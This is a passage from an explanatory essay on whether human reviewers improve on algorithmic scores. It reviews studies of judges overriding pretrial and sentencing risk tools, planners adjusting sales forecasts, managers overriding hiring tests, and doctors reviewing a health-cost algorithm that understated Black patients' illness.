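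Doctors may also lose skill without copying any particular error. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

If doctors absorb a model's errors or lose practice, switching it off will not immediately restore their independent judgement. A hospital would also overestimate the model's value if it tested unaided doctors only after years of use, because their accuracy would already have fallen. It needs a baseline from before the launch or from similar doctors who have never used the model.

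## Do judges improve on risk scores when they override them?

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, neither she nor anyone who later reviews her decision learns whether he would have come to court if released. This makes overrides harder to study in courts than in hospitals, even though American judges have worked with risk scores for years.

A judge sees a defendant's pretrial risk scores at a short hearing soon after the arrest, when she decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of a violent crime. A separate formula, which each court system can adapt to its own policies, turns these into a recommendation that the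 judge can reject.

Judges use sentencing scores after a conviction, when they may weigh punishment and mercy as well as risk. Virginia's state guidelines, for instance, use a risk score to recommend alternatives to prison for some nonviolent offenders. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a COMPAS score at sentencing.

*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on risk-scoring tools and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. That could mean that judges correct bad scores, or only that they take little notice of any score.

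### Outcomes that nobody sees

PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, that the court commissioner called a "close call". The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before, but the Public Safety Assessment recommended releasing him with no conditions, and the commissioner followed that recommendation. Two months later the man came to court with no new crimes on his record. About two months after that, he broke his promise to return for sentencing. If the commissioner had set bail the man couldn't pay, nobody would have seen either result.

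The same gap appears in data on thousands of cases. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with low scores, releases 80 and detains 20, and eight of the 80 get into trouble. The true rate for low scores could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 detained defendants would have got into trouble, to 28%, if all of them would have. Those 20 detentions are the cases where the judge overrode the score, so researchers have no outcomes with which to evaluate the overrides. Lenient overrides are easier to check, because court records show what happens after a judge releases someone whom the score flagged.

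Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A study that ignores this problem can make a judge's decisions look good or bad depending on its assumptions about those defendants.

### Bail overrides in a large city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had developed its own tool and updated it several times with data on local defendants. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the tool would have released.

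In every 1,000 cases, judges released roughly 85 defendants whom the tool had flagged and detained roughly 100 whom it had not. More than half of the detained defendants were held against the tool's recommendation. Judges may not have intended all of these overrides, because the researchers count defendants who cannot pay their bail as detained.

A judge may also override a score because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set its threshold, which isn't a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

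Judges detained some of that 80%, so again we don't know whether those defendants would have committed misconduct if released. With no further information, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. To narrow this range, the researchers use the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants were released. They then do the same for defendants with risk scores below each of several cutoffs.

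Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with following the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random.

Judges can do worse than a lottery if the defendants they jail are less likely to commit misconduct than the ones they release. In the study, judges released 83% of defendants on average, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 132 people per 1,000 defendants. If releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 cases of misconduct, the 170 people in jail would have accounted for only 15 of them. Their misconduct rate would have been about 9%, compared with 15.9% for those released.

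These figures depend on the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, which is where the line ends. If the true rate was 16.7%, near the top of its 95% range, about 21% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, and the judges' choices would look slightly better than chance. The share of judges who did worse than the lottery is also uncertain and could be as low as about 42%. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much more certain, and it held when the researchers counted only new crimes, only missed court dates, or the estimated social cost of each offence.

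### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, which makes them the best evidence for human review in any court. The 10% estimate has a standard error of six points, so it isn't enough on its own to firmly rule out zero. But the differences between judges were not just luck. When the misconduct rate in a judge's earlier cases suggested that she would do one point worse than the tool, she did about 0.7 points worse in later cases.

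Angelova and colleagues split the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups to see what set them apart. A judge counted as high-skill if the probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90%, so some high-skill judges probably did do worse. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's. Luck probably inflates that gap, because the researchers used the judges' results to form the groups.

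The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts the tool already used. They also did not clearly differ in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several characteristics.

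The groups differed in how they used outside information. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, even though these did predict misconduct. A missing telephone number is the kind of false "broken leg" that Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about.

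Low-skill judges also became stricter after news that an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

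In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and less to race. They also made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' success may have come from these conditions rather than from better prediction. That would still be an improvement, but a tool that only recommends release or detention could not make it.

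Fewer judges would outperform a better tool. When Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated model from the same facts, it lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study could see the score, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. The trial in Dane County allows a comparison because, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county printed the Public Safety Assessment for a random half of first hearings and withheld it from the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in judges' decisions.

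*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score and the score alone. The commissioner either releases a defendant on a signature, which costs nothing, or sets cash bail. The counts in the paper's earlier version (2024) allow a comparison of overrides in the two places.

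| How often the decision departed from the recommendation | Mid-Atlantic city, score shown | Dane County, score shown | Dane County, score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommended detention or bail, decision more lenient | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| Score recommended release, decision harsher | 12% | 11% | 15% |

Most of the overrides in Dane County had little to do with the score. Without seeing the score's recommendations, the commissioner would have decided differently from them in 30% of cases. After seeing them, the commissioner still did so in 24%.

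To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers again have to account for outcomes that nobody saw. Randomisation solves this problem because both halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the score, the commissioner sets bail for 250, and 190 of the other 750 commit a new crime. With the score, he sets bail for 260, and 185 of the other 740 commit one.

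If 250 people in each half would offend once released, then without the score the commissioner set bail for 60 of them and needlessly for 190 other people. He also mistakenly released 190, for a total of 380 errors. With the score, he set bail for 65 of the 250 and needlessly for 195 others, and mistakenly released 185, which is also 380 errors. If 300 people in each half would offend, both totals fall to 330. Nobody knows how many people would offend, but as long as the number is the same in each half, it doesn't affect the difference between the totals. That difference equals the change in bail decisions plus twice the change in mistaken releases, here 10 − 10, or zero.

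In the actual study, the commissioner set bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors. They also found no sign that seeing the score helped the commissioner choose better cases to override.

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so the researchers can give only a range for how many errors it would have made. When the score recommended bail and the commissioner released the person, the records show what happened. When the score recommended release and the commissioner set bail, which happened in less than a tenth of cases, it is unknown what the person would have done if released without bail. The researchers calculate the range by assuming the best and then the worst about these people.

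Following the score alone would have led to needless bail significantly more often than the commissioner's decisions did, without clearly preventing more mistaken releases. For new crimes in general, the commissioner's decisions were clearly preferable to following the score alone if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, neither was clearly preferable.

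So the commissioner using the score did better than the score alone, at least in avoiding needless bail. That nearly meets the minimum test for rescuing a flawed model. But he did just as well without the score, so the county gained nothing from the model.

The score's errors also came partly from its threshold. It recommended bail for 36% of defendants, but only about 5% went on to face a new charge or arrest for violence. Any rule that sets bail for 36% of defendants must do so needlessly for about 31%, even if it ranks them perfectly. If the rule sets bail for 25%, that minimum falls to about 20%. The county could have removed much of this disadvantage by raising the threshold, without having anyone review individual cases.

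This may help explain why judges did worse than the score in one place and better in the other. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the tool at the same release rate, so a harsh threshold could not count against the tool. The mid-Atlantic tool was also probably better, which would make it harder for judges to improve on. It ranked local defendants almost as well as a more complex model. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that people in Dane County with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores.

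Danser and colleagues report the final results of the trial, in which commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the score's recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature release when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial gaps did not change significantly either.

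One likely reason is that bail makes little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that the commissioner's bail decision changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect overrides would hardly affect the county's crime figures. Bad overrides would hardly affect them either, so the lack of harm in those figures is weak reassurance.

Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo that it would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). After hearing the final results, the county still described the tool as one that commissioners may use (Dane County, *2024 Year in Review*).

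### Recommendations, blame and disregard

Judges also have reasons to follow or override a score that are unrelated to its accuracy. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a needless detention leaves no record of an error. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations can change these incentives by shielding judges from blame.

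Albright's evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges face milder consequences for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation they followed. This result concerns what judges decided, so the missing outcomes do not affect it, but it also can't show whether the extra lenient decisions were right.

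Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for leniency far more often than reformers had hoped. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Recommendations could still have swayed many borderline decisions while leaving most others unchanged.

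Elections provide another test of judges' motives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny made judges override recommendations less, apparently without helping them tell good ones from bad.

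Some judges don't use the score at all. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. She attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local habits, poor communication with judges, and changes that had left the tool providing little information. A flawed score can do little damage when judges ignore it, but those judges aren't reviewing it either.

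### Overrides and race

Judges can widen racial gaps by treating defendants with the same risk score differently. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Pruss's study, Virginia judges who used a risk score also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

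In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found a similar pattern among online workers who predicted how defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. The score led participants to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. Participants who saw the score were also less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. They had no legal training and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about courts than the Kentucky data. But it shows that the problem can arise without a judge's fear of blame.

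Overrides do not always widen racial gaps. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. In Allegheny County, hotline workers' decisions were also less unequal than they would have been if the workers had followed the score. A court therefore can't assume that review will reduce or increase a score's racial gap, and has to measure the gap in both the scores and the decisions.

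### Aims that a score leaves out

All these comparisons evaluate a departure from the score by what the defendant does next. But a judge may have another aim at sentencing. She may think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance because he is less to blame than a 40-year-old, even if she knows he is more likely to reoffend.

Some risk scores depend heavily on age. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes an analysis by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who estimated that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Scores are highest on average at age 18 and fall steeply until about 30. A judge who refuses on principle to punish people for being young will often override such a score, even if she accepts all its predictions.

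*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to the risk score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other objectives. The 2019 version reports longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. Judges were consistently lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

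The tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Studies of this kind compare defendants on either side of a cut-off, or courts before and after they adopt a tool, so they can measure reoffending across whole groups without guessing what each prisoner would have done if free. By that measure, the judges' overrides cancelled much of the tool's intended benefit. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. Someone who thinks youth is a reason for mercy could reasonably prefer what the judges did.

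This defence is much weaker for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, while Angelova and colleagues note that judges may pursue several aims in sentencing. Some bail judges may pursue other aims anyway. But when the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. A wish to favour one group would not easily explain that result.

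Mercy for young defendants also doesn't explain why judges treat Black and white defendants differently when their scores are the same. If a state wants its courts to show such mercy, it can build the policy into the recommendation, for example by setting a higher threshold for people under 25. Judges would then need to depart from the recommendation only for reasons a rule can't anticipate, such as what a particular defendant understood about his crime.

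A score can do better than judges and still not be good enough to act on. In the mid-Atlantic study, flagged defendants whom judges released were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than unflagged ones. Combined with the overall rate, this implies that about 29% of these flagged defendants missed court or were arrested again. The tool had identified a riskier group, but judges would have needlessly jailed about seven in ten of these people if they had followed its recommendation.

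## Do managers improve forecasts and hiring scores by adjusting them?

Companies often have better records than courts for judging overrides, because a planner who changes a sales forecast usually learns within weeks how much the company sold. Planners also choose how far to raise or lower a forecast, so the records show whether each change went in the right direction and how much of the error it removed. But when a shop orders too little and sells out, its sales understate demand.

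### Changes to sales forecasts

At many companies, software forecasts demand for each product from its past sales, and then staff from sales, marketing and production meet and change the forecasts they disagree with. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

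An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies made drugs, food and household products, and their staff changed 61% to 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose staff changed 8% of weekly forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. The researchers measured error as the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, and left extreme values out of their averages. They counted a change as small if it was below the median size for changes in the same direction at the same company.

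| Type of change | Average error of software | Average error after change | Average error if forecast repeats latest sales | Small changes in right direction | Large changes in right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% | 36% | 61% |
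| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% | 77% | 82% |

Downward changes to forecasts worked well at both the manufacturers and the retailer. Upward changes raised the average error at both, and doubled it at the retailer. At the manufacturers, upward changes slightly lowered the median error, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad changes probably pulled up the average.

This way of measuring error penalizes upward changes more than downward ones. A forecast of 300 for a product that sells 100 has an error of 200%, but a forecast of 100 for a product that sells 300 has an error of only 67%. But this asymmetry can't explain why about half of the retailer's upward changes went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues think staff were too optimistic about sales.

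Downward changes by the retailer's staff cut the average error of its software's forecasts from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the latest week's sales would have given an error of 24.5%. The retailer might have gained more from replacing the software's forecasts with this simple rule than from having staff correct them, although the latest sales figures were still provisional when staff made their forecasts.

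### Why large changes help more

The usual explanation is that planners make a large change when they have reliable outside information, such as plans for a promotion, and a small one as a hedge when they are less sure. Small changes are also often just tinkering. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw patterns in random fluctuations and changed forecasts without any extra information. In one of these, people kept doing so even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money. Small upward changes were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time at the manufacturers and less often at the retailer, which fits this explanation.

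But the researchers used the size of a change as a stand-in for how reliable the planner's information was, which they did not measure. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a more recent study, casts doubt on the explanation. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes typically helped, especially large ones, but there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. A large change is therefore more likely to help than a small one, but its size doesn't prove that the planner knew something the software didn't.

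### Correcting only part of an error

Even a planner with information the software lacks may correct only part of its error. Suppose software forecasts sales of 100 units, but a promotion will raise them to 160. A planner who knows about the promotion would have estimated 150 without seeing the forecast. After seeing it, she moves only 40% of the way from 100 to 150 and settles on 120. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen.

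The planner's change cuts the forecast error from 60 units to 40. The company can truthfully report that review improved the forecast, but two-thirds of the error remains. If the company stocks 120 units, it will fall 40 short of demand. The planner would have been off by only 10 if she had worked alone.

A worse forecast from the software would also make her final forecast worse. If the software had forecast 50, moving 40% of the way to 150 would have taken her to 90, which is off by 70. She knows just as much about the promotion in both cases, but her final error depends heavily on the model's error.

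A planner who doubts her information is right to move the forecast only part of the way toward her own estimate. If the promotion fails and sales stay at 100, a forecast of 120 is off by 20, while her own estimate of 150 would have been off by 50. Anchoring can't explain most of the errors in the four companies. About 46% of downward changes went in the right direction but not far enough, compared with only 17% of the retailer's upward changes. The rest of those upward changes went too far or in the wrong direction.

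People might still be useful as a safeguard if they made bigger corrections to bigger errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, who estimated American pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person. The researchers picked human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, while others could adjust it.

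Participants who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. But the freedom to adjust made the final answers slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when participants had to submit the estimate unchanged.

Participants also handled large errors worse than smaller ones. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were all off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the worst estimates by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Even if every adjustment to the worst estimates had been in the right direction, the adjusted estimates would still have been off by more than 16 percentiles on average.

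This result is less surprising given that participants saw only the facts that the model used and got no feedback on their accuracy. Nothing in those facts marks out a pupil who does much better than they suggest, so participants had little chance of spotting the worst errors. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when reviewers have no outside information. A planner who knows about a promotion that the model doesn't include is better placed to improve its forecast.

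The loss of 0.6 percentiles could also be acceptable if being able to adjust the model persuaded people to use one that was much better than the alternative. In this experiment, the alternative was equally good, so greater use of the model brought no benefit.

### Forecasts from machine learning

The software in the 2009 study used fairly simple formulas, and planners may have less to add to newer systems that learn from more data. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied planners' changes to forecasts from such a system. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that they analysed 30 million forecasts from a major European grocery retailer. On average the changes did not improve accuracy,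 and the planners were again too optimistic.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence that managers can learn. Their paper, *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, covers about 575,000 observations from the period when a multinational retailer replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. So they could track a model's quality to some extent, which hotline workers and judges can rarely do because they see so few clear outcomes.

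Managers also reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from the traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think the managers expected more from AI and were more disappointed when it failed, which resembles algorithm aversion. A manager who overreacts can turn a forecast that was too low into one that is much too high.

Regular feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. When staff at the retailer in the 2006 paper raised forecasts, more than half of one week's error typically carried over into the next, other things being equal. A company can correct such a persistent error automatically, even when planners cause it. In the 2025 study, forecasts improved when the researchers applied a statistical correction for bias after planners made their changes.

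### Overrides and profit

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn a company more money, so some researchers have measured profit directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining products. A new product has little sales history to base a formula on, which probably makes a merchant's knowledge of the market more valuable.

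A later experiment had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain that let merchants change the sales forecasts it fed into an inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention.

The two results may differ because the merchants overrode the tool's decisions in the first experiment, while in the second they changed one input and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. This is only a guess, since the tools and the merchants may have differed too.

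In the experiments, merchants added most for growing products. The later experiment covered 17,476 products, of which 521 were growing, according to the web appendix to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's paper. Merchants' changes reduced the average squared error of forecasts for growing products by about 60% and made almost no difference for established ones. About two-thirds of the total profit gain came from the tenth of products that had earned the most, and most of the rest came from the next tenth. For some less profitable products, the merchants' changes reduced profits.

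The appendix also gives a condition for when changes make forecasts less erratic. Let ε be the software's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change. The new error is ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The middle term is the variance that the merchant's changes add. The last term is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes reduce the total only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In the experiment, the changes added about 2,361 to the variance and the covariance was about −2,065, so the net effect was 2,361 − 4,130, a reduction of roughly 1,770. A merchant who has real outside information about some forecasts can still fail to reduce the total if she also changes many forecasts for which she has no such information.

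### Hiring against a test

Outcomes are also missing in hiring, because a company never learns how well most of the applicants it rejected would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. How long a new worker stayed mattered a great deal, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left had stayed no more than 99 days. The firms introduced a job test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

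After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, so managers made better choices with the test than without it. Hoffman and colleagues then examined whether overriding the test helped. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. The 445 managers made, on average, 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. At the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that these managers were giving up longer stays for more productive workers. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed,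 those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

Some exceptions may only be apparent, because the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overridden the test. However, the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this problem is less likely.

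A manager might also have had a good reason to pass over the green applicants that month. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom managers had passed over but hired later. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. These comparisons may favour the test, because managers eventually found the passed-over applicants good enough to hire.

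The study doesn't show that firms should ban exceptions. It compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and some managers may have had valuable information. The managers in the study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

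## Can reviewers correct a model that predicts the wrong thing?

The firms that used the job test wanted workers who stayed, so a worker's length of stay was a reasonable measure of whether an exception was a good idea. Many models predict something further from what their users want. Wang and colleagues compare what the model predicts with what its users want for each of the eight systems they examined. Some colleges want to know who will drop out, but their model predicts only whether a student will still be there next autumn. Hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but ImpactPro, a product they use, predicts health-care costs.

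### Why nothing in the file looks wrong

Suppose a model predicts that two women will each cost their insurer $10,000 next year. The first has three chronic illnesses and sees her specialists regularly. The second has five, but she misses many appointments because the clinic is two bus rides away and she loses pay whenever she goes. Both predictions turn out to be right, even though the second woman needed more help.

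A doctor who opens the second woman's file will find nothing that contradicts the score, because the inputs are true and the prediction fits her past bills. Allegheny workers could check a false input against the file. The outcome won't reveal the problem either, as it soon does for a planner who overestimates sales. The doctor would learn that the prediction was correct and might trust the model more.

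Someone who monitors the model's overall accuracy could miss the fault too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that under the European Union's AI Act, overseers seem to be responsible for checking a system's accuracy against what its provider expects. A model that predicts costs as accurately as its provider expects would pass that check.

### A health score that predicted spending

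*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a score that a large American academic hospital used to choose patients for a care programme. The programme offered people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

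The model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. The researchers compared its scores with the later health and spending of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

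Health care spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending would understate how ill Black patients were.

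A doctor would struggle to notice this gap in her own practice. Suppose she has 16 white and 4 Black patients near the 97th percentile, and the number of illnesses has a standard deviation of two. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.1 illnesses between the groups' averages, as large as the real gap. The researchers could see the pattern because they had thousands of patients and chose to compare the score with illness as well as spending.

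### Doctors' decisions and a new target

The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th, it sent their primary care doctors information from medical records and insurance claims and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. Doctors therefore had evidence of illness as well as the score, though they may not have known that the score predicted spending.

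Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated which patients would have filled the same number of places under four other rules. Two of these rules kept the actual enrolment rate at each score and changed only which patients with that score were enrolled.

| How the hospital fills the places | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses among enrolled patients |
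|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with the same score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with the same score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted spending overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Black patients' share of the places was 0.9 percentage points higher than under a random draw, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised it by 8.6 points, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of that gain. The patients they chose also had no more chronic illness than randomly chosen patients with the same scores. A model trained to predict illness would have selected patients with more than twice as much chronic illness.

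The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home, and a doctor might reasonably choose someone who would benefit more over someone who was sicker. The measure also favours the new model, because the researchers trained it to predict chronic illness. Still, if doctors were correcting for the mismatch, the patients they enrolled should have been sicker than patients chosen at random, unless the rules excluded many of the sickest.

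Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target to an index that combined health with spending. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test of the new scores doesn't show how enrolment would change once doctors used them.

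Predicting illness instead of spending also involves a tradeoff. In the researchers' models, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted spending accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of chronic illnesses. The 3% with the highest predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of chronic illnesses. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer to predict spending, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's original choice reasonable, but they note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for, and a doctor reviewing one patient's file can't make that decision for it.

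### Reviewers who knew about the bias

Doctors might do better if someone told them about the flaw. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers who had such a warning. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

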